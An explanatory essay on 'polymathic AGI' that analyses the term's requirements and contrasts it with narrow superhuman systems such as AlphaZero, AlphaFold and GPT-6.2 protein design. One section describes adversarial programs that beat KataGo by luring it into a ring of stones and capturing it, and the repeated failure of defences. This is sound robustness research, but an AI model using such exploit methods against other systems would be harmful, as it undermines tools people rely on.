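# Polymathic artificial general intelligence: what the term means and how it differs from superhuman performance in one domain

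## Where the term comes from and what it requires

Polymathic artificial general intelligence, or polymathic AGI, is a hypothetical machine that would outperform the best human experts in many sciences and humanities at once and find connections between those fields that people had missed. The phrase comes from Craig Mundie, a former supercomputer designer who was Microsoft's chief research and strategy officer until he retired in 2014. Thomas Friedman, the foreign affairs columnist of the *New York Times*, popularized it in columns in October 2024 and November 2025. Neither man has defined a test for polymathic AGI, so readers have to infer its requirements from their wording.

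### Models, narrow systems and general intelligence

Most current AI systems are trained models. A model is a large mathematical function that takes in numbers representing, for example, the pixels of an image, the positions of chess pieces or a text, and outputs numbers representing a label, a move or a next word. The output also depends on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has billions of them. A training program sets these automatically, starting from random values. It runs an example through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and works out whether a small increase or decrease in each parameter would reduce the error. It then adjusts every parameter slightly in the better direction and repeats the process with more examples, many millions of times.

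A large language model is trained to predict text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training on an enormous collection of writing raises the probability of the tokens that actually came next. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on problems with checkable solutions. The result is a general-purpose model, which takes on tasks from many domains without anyone rebuilding it for each. A domain is a field with its own problems, methods and standards of success, such as chess, protein structure or art history. A narrow system works in only one domain. Transfer occurs when training in one domain improves results in another, and it is the main technical reason to hope that one broad model might do better than many separate ones.

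The usual vocabulary ranks narrow AI lowest, then AGI, then superintelligence. In IBM's explainer *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, Bergmann and Downie (2024) define AGI as a hypothetical stage at which a system can match or exceed human cognitive abilities on any task. The glossary of *The newbie's guide to navigating AI futures* defines superintelligence as general intelligence far beyond the human level. TechTarget's *Artificial general intelligence* classes all of today's AI as narrow, but that description is obsolete because general-purpose language models are plainly broad. People disagree about whether these models are general in the sense AGI requires.

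They disagree partly because the word has no fixed meaning. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, list the "illusion of consensus" as one of six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. Metzl, in *Smarter machines are going to need wiser humans*, objects to the idea behind the word, that intelligence is a single scale on which machines are now below people and will later be above them. The objection has some force, because AI systems show what researchers call jaggedness. One system's ability can differ greatly between tasks that people find about equally hard, so the system has no single position on such a scale. Others say that AGI already exists. Four researchers argued in a *Nature* commentary, which Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports, that existing systems are generally intelligent by reasonable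 standards. In September 2026 Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI both said that AGI had arrived, but AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

### The history of the phrase

Mundie was applying the word "polymath" to machines by October 2019. At COSM, a technology conference, he told the audience to think of themselves as raising a "polymath machine prodigy" that could reason across moral and economic domains better than people can, according to Mind Matters' *Machines Will Soon Know Better Than Your Doctor*. His argument began with people. Human capacity to learn is finite, he said, and so human experts are becoming narrower and narrower specialists. The evidence on the machine side was thin at that date. He cited AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the best Go players, and systems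 with 1.5 billion parameters that in his view were generating ideas of their own. When the futurist George Gilder asked whether these machines showed creativity or only problem-solving, Mundie conceded that it was "not creativity per se". (The centre that publishes Mind Matters sponsored the conference and argues for human exceptionalism, so the sceptics get plenty of room in the report.)

A year later, in an interview in Mind Matters' *Top Tech Analyst* (2020), Mundie said he did not know whether machines would ever have "true general intellect". He did not need to know, because "mastery of enough domains in a single machine" would let it solve problems that people cannot, and the one he wanted solved was health. In the abstract of a talk at Oxford, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), he expected "polymathic machine intelligences", which he also called "multi-domain-specific systems",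 to come before fully general ones. He predicted that people would then help machines to understand a subject, where until then machines had helped people. In about 2023 he told the magazine Worth that the greatest power of such machines would be their "polymathic ability to reason in high-dimensional spaces", again using human biology as the example.

*Genesis*, by Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt (2024), gives polymaths a large part in its account of progress. Diana, a blogger on technology and the future, writes that Kissinger treated them as essential engines of civilisation. According to survival8's summary of the first chapter, *Discovery (Chapter 1)* (2026), Leonardo, Ibn al-Haytham and John von Neumann crossed between fields, but a lifetime is barely long enough to master one, and AI could become the "ultimate polymath" because it does not share that limit. The summary also repeats the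 book's image of fields of knowledge as islands joined underwater by land that no one has surveyed. The image assumes that the fields are connected, but how many undiscovered links exist, and how many are worth having, is an empirical question.

Friedman had been writing about AI with Mundie's help since at least 2023, when his column *I just saw AI magic, and it's the future* opened with a session the two men had together. He used the term shortly before the 2024 presidential election, in a column that Oman Observer reprinted under license as *A Harris presidency Is the only way to stay ahead of AI* (2024). He wrote that polymathic AI goes beyond being smarter than people in a single domain. It will have mastered "physics, chemistry, biology, materials science, mathematics, medicine, astronomy, Shakespeare, art history" and many other fields "better than any human ever could", and will see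 patterns across all of them that no human could see. He quoted Mundie as saying this was "quite conceivable" within three to five years.

The second definition comes from a November 2025 column in which Friedman proposed calling the present era "the Polycene", another term coined by Mundie. The column was originally titled *Welcome to Our New Era. What Do We Call It?*, and the *Straits Times* reprinted it as *The Post-Cold War era is over* (2025). The subjects listed are now physics, chemistry, biology, computer science, philosophy, Mozart, Shakespeare and baseball. Friedman now describes a machine that reasons across the disciplines "at a high dimensional level" and produces breakthroughs beyond any human, rather than one that sees patterns, as he did in 2024. He mentions sceptics who think nobody will ever build it, but agrees with Mundie that the question is when. Internet Society's *Entering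 a New Era of Human Civilization* (2026) records the two men's discussion of the theme at Stanford in January 2026.

The meaning of the phrase changed between 2022 and 2024. At Oxford, "polymathic" meant mastery of several domains but not yet the generality of AGI. In Friedman's columns, it means surpassing every human in every listed subject. That is well beyond the usual definition of AGI, which requires only that a machine match people, and close to what others call superintelligence. The later meaning is still less demanding than AGI in one respect, because it covers only the listed fields of learning, while AGI covers any cognitive task. A system with uneven abilities could surpass every physicist and Shakespeare scholar and still fail at some office job.

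Others use similar terms. Eric Schmidt, Mundie's co-author and a former chief executive of Google, talks about people having a "polymath in their pocket", and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, prefers "polydisciplinary". The astrophysicist Ho leads Polymathic AI, a research collaboration that trains large models on several sciences. The economist Robin Hanson writes about "polymath LLMs" (large language models). Most of these ideas are more modest than Friedman's, and none requires a machine to beat the best human in every field.

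Friedman's reliance on one adviser has drawn criticism. According to The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI*, the cognitive scientist objected that his claims about advanced AI lacked scientific evidence and that training data could explain his examples, such as a system "teaching itself" a new language. She was responding to his columns on superintelligence and on cooperation with China. Her objection to the examples does not refute the definition, but it does mean that they should not be used to support it. Mundie's biography at Oxford also lists OpenAI among the companies he has invested in or advised.

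### Three conditions

Friedman's sentences contain three separate demands. The depth condition concerns one field at a time: the system outperforms the best human in it. Write S(f) for the system's score in a field f, and H(f) for the highest score of any person in that field. The system meets the depth condition in f if

S(f) > H(f).

The breadth condition asks for the same inequality across a long list of fields F, humanities included, from one and the same system:

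S(f) > H(f) for every field f in F.

H(f) refers to a different person in each field, which makes the breadth condition much harder to meet than it may look. Suppose there are only three fields, with scores from 0 to 100. The best physicist scores 95 in physics and 30 in each of the others, and the best historian and best composer do the same in their own fields. Each of them averages about 52. A system that scores 90 in every field has an average far above anyone alive, but it does not meet the depth condition in any field, because the best person in each scores 95. A high average on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) therefore does not show that a system is a polymathic AGI in Friedman's sense.

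The inequalities also require a score. Chess has ratings, but there is no comparable number for mastery of Shakespeare. Friedman's own wording is even stronger, since he writes of what any human "ever could" do. Nobody can look up the best performance humans are capable of, so the depth condition has to use the best performance on record.

The cross-domain condition is that the system finds true and useful connections between fields that people had not found. This has no natural score. To say that a system meets the condition is to claim that certain discoveries exist, and each one has to be checked for whether it is true, useful and new. The standard in the columns is again higher than anyone could verify, because it requires insights that no human could have had. The record can show that people had not found a connection, but it is nearly impossible to prove that they could not have found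 it, especially since a good connection often looks obvious afterwards.

A machine could have both depth and breadth without meeting the third condition. It could answer every question in physics and medicine better than any specialist, yet never apply a result from one to the other unless a user asked. Finding a link between two fields also does not require being the best in either. In *The Promise of Polymath LLMs*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson writes that most of his contributions came from applying existing knowledge in one field to the problems of another. A person who knows N fields can look for links in N(N−1)/2 pairs, so the opportunities grow much faster than the number of fields learned. Friedman's 2024 list names nine fields, which make 36 pairs; a hundred fields make 4,950. Hanson says so many pairs are neglected because scholars in one field will not accept the expert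 version of another field's ideas if it differs from the popular version they know, and because organisers of a meeting on two subjects invite prestigious names in each instead of people who work on the overlap.

The formula counts places to look for links, and many of them may have none. It is hard to say, for example, what baseball has to offer the study of Mozart. A machine that can generate candidate links by the million also faces the "file drawer problem", which the mathematician Bill Dembski raised with Mind Matters at the 2019 conference. Someone can always pick a few items that seem to make sense from a large enough pile of machine output. Evidence for the cross-domain condition therefore has to include the failures, or at least some idea of how many there were.

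### What "high-dimensional" means

Mundie's favourite adjective comes from mathematics, where a dimension is one number in a description. A person's height and weight give a point on a sheet of paper, and a third number makes it a point in three-dimensional space. A thousand numbers also give a point, but in a space that nobody can draw.

In a hypothetical blood test for two proteins, healthy people's levels rise and fall together, so readings of (8, 8), (10, 10) and (12, 12) are all common. A patient's reading of (12, 8) is unusual only as a combination, because plenty of healthy people have a 12 for the first protein and plenty have an 8 for the second. A doctor can see this at a glance with two proteins. But a test for 1,000 proteins has 499,500 pairs, by the same formula as Hanson's, and more than 166 million groups of three, and a disease might show up only in some still larger group.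 This is roughly what Mundie means when he calls human biology "too complicated for humans".

As a requirement, though, "high-dimensional" adds little. Every large language model turns each token into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers and computes with such lists throughout, so even a poor model works in a high-dimensional space. People also handle many measurements at once when they recognise a face. Friedman's phrase about reasoning at a "higher" dimensional level than a human wrongly treats a larger number of dimensions as a higher level of reasoning. Mundie himself sometimes uses the term loosely, for any problem with many interacting parts. On Lynn Thoman's podcast, in *AI Will Transform the World*, he applies it to the question of how to govern AI. To meet the cross-domain condition, a system has to find connections that turn out to be true, regardless of how many dimensions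 it works in.

### A polymath, a chess engine and a search engine

Three familiar cases show how far apart the conditions lie.

| | Depth | Breadth | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human polymath | In one or two fields at most | No | Yes |
| Chess engine | Yes, in chess | No | No |
| Search engine | No | No | No |

Strictly, no person can meet the depth condition, because the best human in a field can match H(f) but not exceed it. Someone like von Neumann can set the value of H(f) in a field or two and do very good work in several more. Such people are remarkable mostly for what the last column describes. The chess engine is the reverse case, since it beats every living player but its skill doesn't carry over to any other subject.

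The search engine is the most instructive of the three because it seems to have breadth although it has not mastered the fields it covers. Its index includes every field on Friedman's lists, and no librarian could match its speed, but it retrieves what people have written about an unsolved problem without solving it. If it returns a paper on blood chemistry next to a paper on diet, the reader has to notice that one bears on the other.

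### What the definition leaves open

The lists of fields are illustrations, and they oddly mix whole sciences with single artists. Friedman's two lists share only physics, chemistry, biology and Shakespeare. Mastery of baseball might mean playing it, managing a team or knowing its statistics, and a machine without a body could attempt only the last two. Because the breadth condition applies to every field on the list, the choice of fields can decide whether a system meets it. Ten sciences with checkable answers would be a far easier target than ten subjects in which experts disagree about what good work is.

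"Any human" suggests comparing the machine with one person, which is fair in chess, but little modern science is the work of one person. Let T(f) be the score of the best team in a field. A team can always defer to its best member, so T(f) is at least H(f), and in particle physics, where thousands of people may sign one paper, it is much greater. A machine could outperform every individual expert and still trail the institutions where those experts work. Friedman's 2025 column contains a good argument for the tougher standard, though he makes it about trade. He quotes the economist Eric Beinhocker on the "division of knowledge" and gives the example of a phone chip that depends on Californian design, Taiwanese manufacture, Dutch lithography machines and Japanese materials science. No individual could make that chip. Since people already combine expertise across fields when a problem demands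 it, the natural comparison for a polymathic machine is a team of experts from different fields.

Mundie's statements differ on whether all this has to happen inside one model. In 2020 he wanted the domains "in a single machine", but in 2022 he wrote of "systems". Even a single machine could contain several trained models. In the same column, Friedman describes computer chips that engineers now assemble from "chiplets", each with a specialised role, and sell as one package. An AI system could be built the same way, with a coordinating program that sends each question to the right specialist model. If the package counts as one system, it could meet the breadth condition by adding narrow systems one at a time. The cross-domain condition is harder to meet this way, because a link between two fields has to come from a component that can work with both, and a program that only forwards questions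 cannot supply it.

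## AlphaZero and AlphaFold: better than any person in one domain

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaZero, which plays chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Both are narrow systems that outdo every person at problems people had worked on for decades, so they are among the best evidence that a machine can meet the depth condition. Their methods also bear on whether success in one field brings a machine closer to success in another.

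### How AlphaZero learns

Strong chess programs used to rely on human expertise. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, and the later program Stockfish scored a position by adding up features such as material, pawn structure and king safety. Experts picked the features and helped set their weights, and the program then searched millions of continuations. This never worked well for Go, because nobody could find good rules of thumb for judging a position. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which replaced the hand-picked features with a neural network and was given no knowledge beyond the rules of each game.

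The network takes in a position s and returns a pair:

(p, v) = f(s).

Here p is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move, used as a first guess at which moves are worth considering. The number v is an estimate of how the game will end for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

AlphaZero then checks these guesses by looking ahead. It plays out many imaginary continuations from the current position, and at each step it picks the move with the highest value of

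Q + C · P · √N / (1 + n).

Q is the average value the search has found so far after making that move, and P is the network's probability for it. N is the number of times the search has visited the position, n is the number of times it has tried the move, and C sets how much the search explores. Suppose C is 1 and the search has visited a position 100 times. It has tried one move 80 times, with Q = 0.5 and P = 0.6, which gives a score of about 0.57. It has tried another only 4 times, with Q = 0.4 and P = 0.2, which gives 0.8. The search tries the second move next, even though its average so far is lower. Over many rounds, the search visits moves that keep turning out well more often. AlphaZero turns the visit counts into a new list of probabilities, π, and uses it to choose a move.

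To get training data, AlphaZero plays both sides of a game in this way until the end, when the rules give a result z of −1, 0 or +1. The training program then adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

The term (z − v)² penalises a wrong forecast of the result. If the network gives v = 0.2 in a game that the player goes on to win, the penalty is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The term containing π and log p is smallest when p equals π, so it pushes the network's first guesses towards the moves that the search preferred. The remaining term keeps the parameters from growing too large.

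The process works because looking ahead usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. Once the network has learned to guess those moves, the next search starts from better guesses and finds still better moves. DeepMind trained the network for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, almost 2.9 billion positions in all, and used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate the games.

### Results against the strongest programs

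*AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports matches between the trained systems and the 2016 computer champion in chess, the 2017 computer champion in shogi, and DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero in Go. Each program had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move.

| Game | Opponent | AlphaZero's result | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses | 9 hours |
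| Shogi | Elmo | Won 91.2% of games | 12 hours |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | Won 61% of games | 13 days |

AlphaZero won 155 chess games against Stockfish and lost 6, but most games were draws. Counting each draw as half a point, it scored 57.5%, an advantage of about 50 points on the Elo chess rating scale. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* reports that AlphaZero also won all the additional matches, which were played from common human openings, against a newer Stockfish, or against a Stockfish with a book of prepared openings. It still beat Stockfish with a tenth of the thinking time. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, so its network must have been very good at selecting which lines to examine. The two programs ran on different kinds of hardware, so their methods can't be compared exactly.

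All of these opponents were programs, not people. The evidence that AlphaZero meets the depth condition is that it beat the best programs, which had already overtaken the best human players. This inference holds only if strength is transitive, meaning that a player who beats the champion will also beat everyone the champion beats. That assumption is safe enough for most purposes in chess, but it fails badly in Go, as the experiments on KataGo show.

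### One method, three separate players

Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance of AlphaZero for each game, starting from random parameters every time. The network design, the search and nearly all the settings stayed the same. Training produced three sets of parameters, each good for one game. The chess network takes in a chess board and puts out chess moves, so it cannot choose a legal move in Go. The 13 days of training for Go used nothing the chess network had learned in its nine hours.

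*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, credits AlphaZero with being the first to show that a program can be both general and strong. This is right about the algorithm, but DeepMind used it to train a separate network for each game, so none of the resulting players was a polymath. DeepMind's announcement makes this easy to miss because it described AlphaZero as "a single system" that had mastered three games.

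Even a single network that played all three games would have done little to meet the breadth condition, because the games are similar. In each, two players take turns, both see the whole board, and fixed rules decide the result. Silver and colleagues thought the algorithm might be able to master any game of this kind. They also acknowledged that AI systems of the time often failed when a task changed even slightly.

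### How a weak program beat KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learns by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. With enough search, it is far stronger than any professional in normal play. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a second program, called an adversary, trained solely to beat KataGo.

The adversary had the same sort of network and search, but it trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of against itself. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it. While searching, it could run KataGo's network to predict the reply to a move, but it had no access to the network's parameters. It played early, weak versions of KataGo first, then stronger ones as its win rate rose.

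The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Wang and colleagues closed this loophole with a hand-written rule, and the adversary then lost all of 1,000 games. They trained a new adversary against the patched version, and it found a much deeper fault. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

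More search helps KataGo surprisingly little against the adversary. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which the team estimates puts it well beyond human strength, it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. At a million positions per move, it lost 82% of 50 games. At ten million, where a single move can take over an hour on good consumer hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

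The adversary plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. People can also learn its strategy. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a professional would beat practically anyone.

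Other Go programs have the same weakness. Ring attacks also work against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Wang and colleagues cite a parallel experiment in which another group's attack on a replica of AlphaZero won 90% of games when the replica did not search and 65% when it searched 800 positions per move.

### Attempts to repair it

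From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's training games, 0.08% at first, began from ring positions. The original adversary soon almost never won, but after further training it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, with a slightly different ring.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences. The simplest was more of the same training. KataGo's May 2024 network had received much more of it, but a new adversary that built larger rings still beat it in 56% of games, even at 65,536 visits. Another adversary used an unrelated trick to win 91% of games against a slightly older network at 512 visits. In these games, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then cannot retake, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The blunder is odd because the network's input marks the moves that this rule prohibits.

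Next, the team ran nine rounds of training in which KataGo trained against each new adversary and a fresh adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The final version beat all the adversaries it had trained against, but a new adversary trained with less than 5% as much computation won 81% of games against it at 512 visits. Finally, the team built a Go program on a vision transformer to test whether the usual network design was to blame, and ring attacks beat that program too.

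Go players know that a group of stones dies when no free points are left beside it. An amateur can apply that principle to a ring as easily as to any other shape by counting the free points. KataGo's network learned from billions of positions in its own games to judge which groups are safe, but what it learned does not extend reliably to rings. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because an opponent identical to oneself has the same blind spots and never punishes them. KataGo therefore has superb judgement in positions that Go players usually reach, but lacks the simple understanding that would extend that judgement to unusual ones.

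The experiments are a little unfair as a comparison with people, because no human champion has faced an opponent who practised for months against a frozen copy of the champion's brain. People might have exploitable habits too. The defences also made attacks harder, and much more adversarial training might one day make them impractical to find. But amateurs avoid these blunders without special preparation, so practice against a frozen copy can explain only part of KataGo's vulnerability.

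If strong players can beat the strongest programs, the programs may not meet the depth condition at all. One online essay is titled *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. Whether that is right depends on what S(f), the system's score in a field, measures. KataGo's average result against people playing ordinary Go is far above the best human's, but its worst-case result, against someone who knows about the rings, is terrible. For a machine doing scientific research, the average probably matters more, because no opponent is searching for its weaknesses. But a system that is 99% confident until just before it loses would be dangerous to rely on in a field where no person can check its work.

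### How AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. By 2021, biologists had determined about 100,000 structures, but they knew billions of protein sequences (the order of amino acids along each chain). *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes AlphaFold 2, the second version of a program that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence.

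To predict a protein's shape, AlphaFold first collects related sequences, mostly versions of the same protein in other species, and lines them up with the protein's own. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often worsens the fit until a mutation in the other restores it. Over millions of years, the two positions tend to change together, so positions that vary together are probably close in space, even if they are far apart along the chain.

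The network keeps one table of the aligned sequences and another with an entry for every pair of amino acids, and it passes information between the two. It also pushes the pairs towards geometric consistency. For example, if amino acid A is 5 units from B, and B is 5 units from C, A and C can be at most 10 units apart. A later part of the network treats each amino acid as a loose piece in space. All the pieces start at the same point, and the network moves and turns them step by step into a folded chain. It then feeds the result back in and refines it. The output is the coordinates of all the atoms except hydrogen.

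AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured protein structures. The team then used a trained version to predict the structures of about 350,000 more proteins, kept the most confident predictions, and trained again on those and the archive.

A small extra network produces the confidence score, a number from 0 to 100 for each amino acid that estimates how closely AlphaFold has reproduced the distances between neighbouring atoms. The true structure is known during training, so the training program can calculate the real score and train the extra network to predict it. Jumper and colleagues checked the predictions on 10,795 protein chains newer than the training data. On average, a predicted score of 90 corresponded to a real score of about 89, and the correlation between predicted and real scores was 0.76. Biologists can therefore use the score to decide which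 parts of a structure to rely on, although it doesn't guarantee that any one part is correct. KataGo's estimate of its chances of winning was wrong in positions unlike its training games, and AlphaFold's confidence score, which is also learned, could in principle fail in the same way on a very unusual protein.

### How accurate it is, and what it cannot answer

The most convincing test was CASP14, held in 2020. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* describes the design of CASP, a contest that has run since 1994. Entrants predict protein structures while laboratories are still measuring them, so nobody can look up the answers, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the measurements. AlphaFold's median error was 0.96 ångströms, measured along the protein's backbone and leaving out the worst-fitting 5% of each protein. The next best entry had a median error of 2.8 ångströms. An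 ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. On a later sample of 3,144 protein chains with no close relative of known structure in the training data, AlphaFold's median error was 1.46 ångströms, still about the width of an atom.

The gain for biology was large. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (2021), Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues used AlphaFold to predict the structures of nearly all human proteins. Decades of experiments had determined the structure of only 17% of the amino acids in those proteins.

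AlphaFold meets the depth condition in structure prediction, but the best human score, H(f), was close to zero because no biochemist could write down thousands of atomic coordinates from a sequence. More meaningful comparisons are with other programs and with laboratory measurements of structures. AlphaFold matched the laboratory measurements in most cases. Any competent biochemist is still better than AlphaFold at biochemistry as a whole, because AlphaFold can only predict structures.

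AlphaFold cannot determine what a protein is for, whether blocking it would treat a disease, or which experiment to do next. Many proteins change shape as they work, and some stretches have no fixed shape, so one set of coordinates is at best a partial description. The 2021 version does not predict the metal atoms that some proteins hold, although it often leaves a space of the right shape for them. It also does not estimate how strongly a drug would bind. Other researchers had to build new models for that, such as Boltz-2 in 2025.

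### AlphaFold as evidence for a polymathic machine

The Worth article in which Mundie praised the "polymathic ability" of future machines uses AlphaFold as its example. The example is the magazine's, not a quotation from Mundie. The article mentions the more than 200 million structures AlphaFold has predicted, a job conventional methods had not managed in decades, and immediately turns to Mundie's prediction that machines will be able to understand human biology.

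AlphaFold supports part of this. It found regularities in more protein sequences and structures than anyone could hold in mind, and it made predictions that biologists could confirm. It is therefore a counterexample to the view that science can predict only what people can comprehend.

AlphaFold is not evidence of polymathy, though, because it works in one domain and doesn't connect it to others. Its developers were the ones who combined fields. They took an idea from evolutionary biology, added constraints from physics and geometry, and used a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. Mundie hopes for "a full model of human biology understood by these machines". Such a model would have to cover cells, organs, diet, infection and ageing, and most of those have no dataset comparable to the Protein Data Bank.

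### A general-purpose model designs proteins

A better test of the polymathic idea is whether one broad model can do what the specialised ones do. OpenAI published such a test in November 2026, titled *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. It covers protein design, which is the reverse of prediction. A scientist knows what a protein should do and needs a shape and a sequence that will do it.

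In the main experiment GPT-6.2, a general-purpose language model, received the structures of five target proteins, each marked where a small new protein should attach. It wrote code that generated shapes for the new proteins. A specialised model, SolubleMPNN, supplied the amino acid sequences, and other specialised models helped choose which candidates to make. OpenAI's partner Onava tested 322 candidates in the laboratory, and 35, or about 11%, bound to their targets. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) gives the number for each target.

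| Target | Candidates that bound |
|---|---|
| IL-17A | 18 |
| VEGF-A | 8 |
| PD-L1, which some cancers use to evade the immune system | 5 |
| IL-7Rα | 3 |
| TrkA | 1 |

A protein picked at random would almost never bind to a chosen target, so an 11% success rate is an achievement for a model that wasn't built for biology. But several programs together produced that result. GPT-6.2 contributed the shapes, and the figure counts only the candidates selected with help from specialised software.

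Higher rates have been reported for specialised models. Biohub (2026), a biomedical research organisation, found that between 36% and 88% of the small proteins it designed with its ESMFold2 model bound in tests, depending on the target. The size of the gap is uncertain because only PD-L1 appears in both sets of targets, and because strict selection before the laboratory stage and a loose definition of binding both raise the rate.

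In a second experiment, GPT-6.2 supplied the sequences itself. It was given a small protein attached to its target, with the protein's original sequence hidden, and had to propose a new sequence. For the target MDM2, 75 of 88 designs bound, compared with 26 of 42 for VEGF-A and 8 of 59 for PD-1. Across three new shapes, 14 of 107 designs bound. In another test, GPT-6.2 redesigned the parts of six small antibodies that attach to their target, and 128 of 182 versions still bound.

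UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*, summarizing *Nature*'s coverage, reports that some scientists suspect the model is partly reproducing proteins from its training data. OpenAI has not said which biological data it used, so the suspicion is hard to dismiss. The low rate for the new shapes is consistent with it, but the rate for PD-1 was about as low, even though proteins that bind PD-1 were already known. HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功* (2026) reports that 38 of the 123 successful sequences shared only 30% to 50% of their amino acids with the originals. Plain copying would not produce such sequences, although knowledge of related proteins might.

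The model's ability is very uneven, even within this science. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效* reports that GPT-6.2 predicted how a small molecule sits in a protein with about 93% accuracy, against 50% for the specialised DiffDock-L. An unreleased OpenAI model also scored 43.7% at building proteins around a given fragment, against 27.8% for RFdiffusion, a specialised design program. Both specialised programs are a few years old, so these results do not show that a general model beats the best specialist available.

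The general models do badly at AlphaFold's task. The TM-score compares a predicted structure with the real one on a scale from 0 to 1, and biologists usually want at least 0.5 to say that two proteins have the same overall fold. GPT-5.6 averaged 0.16, GPT-6.2 averaged 0.26 and the unreleased model averaged 0.38. The scores are rising but are still far below that of ESMFold2, which averaged 0.93.

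Joy Jiao, who heads life sciences research at OpenAI, calls the work a proof of feasibility and says that key stages still need specialised systems. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI: GPT-6.2 AI Helped Design Proteins That Bound to Targets* that the structural biologist Martin Pačesa expects specialists to remain better at most individual tasks. But some other researchers told *Nature* that general models may eventually overtake even AlphaFold. UA.News also describes some evidence for this view. In tests by Xinming Tu of the company Phylo, Anthropic's latest Claude models beat specialised protein models at predicting the sequences of little-known bacterial proteins.

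The general model's clear advantage is flexibility. A scientist can change its task by changing the written instructions, whereas a specialised model might need new software or more training. This is a step towards breadth, but the experiments do not establish that breadth itself helps with biology. OpenAI points out that the model's written reasoning draws on mathematics, physics and chemistry. Showing that knowledge of those subjects improves its work in biology would require comparing two models that differ only in whether they were trained on them, and successive versions of GPT differ in many other ways.

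### Why narrow success is possible

AlphaZero and AlphaFold had advantages that few scientific problems offer.

| | Goal | How to score an attempt | Source of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Win the game | Apply the rules to the final position | Self-play, in any quantity |
| AlphaFold | Match the measured structure | Compare the atoms with a known answer | About 100,000 measured structures |
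| Designing a protein that binds | Attach to the target | Make the protein and test it | A few hundred laboratory tests per study |

A clear goal lets a training program distinguish better attempts from worse ones, and it can do so billions of times if scoring each attempt takes little computing. John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold work, gives much of the credit to an early prototype that produced "wrong answers at incredible speed", which made it easy to try adventurous ideas. The remark is from an *MIT Technology Review* interview excerpted in Brothers Judd Blog's *THERE’LL BE TIME ENOUGH FOR COUNTING* (2025).

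A program can easily generate training examples in Go because the rules of the game are a perfect simulator. AlphaFold's examples were extremely hard to produce, but other people had already produced them. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, stresses that AlphaFold was built on decades of experimental work. If an average structure took half a year, 100,000 structures represent 50,000 years of laboratory work, and all of them were published in one archive and in one format. Protein design has no such supply of existing results for its last step, since the only real test of a new protein is to make it. Designers therefore use structure-prediction models as a cheap substitute for most laboratory tests, and make only the few hundred candidates that look best.

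### Why it does not add up to breadth

None of these advantages carries over from one domain to another. A billion games of chess provide no data on protein structures, for example. Even when the algorithm stays the same, as AlphaZero's did, somebody has to find or make a goal, a scoring method and examples for each new domain.

The famous successes are also a biased sample. DeepMind chose board games and protein structure largely because they suited the method, so succeeding at both is weak evidence that the method would work in a field that suits it less. Structure prediction is also only one task within biology, and biology is only one entry on Friedman's list. A machine that was superhuman at every biological task with a clear measure of success and plenty of existing data would still not do much of what biologists do, such as deciding which question is worth a year's work. A collection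 of narrow systems, an approach that some people defend, would have the same gaps.

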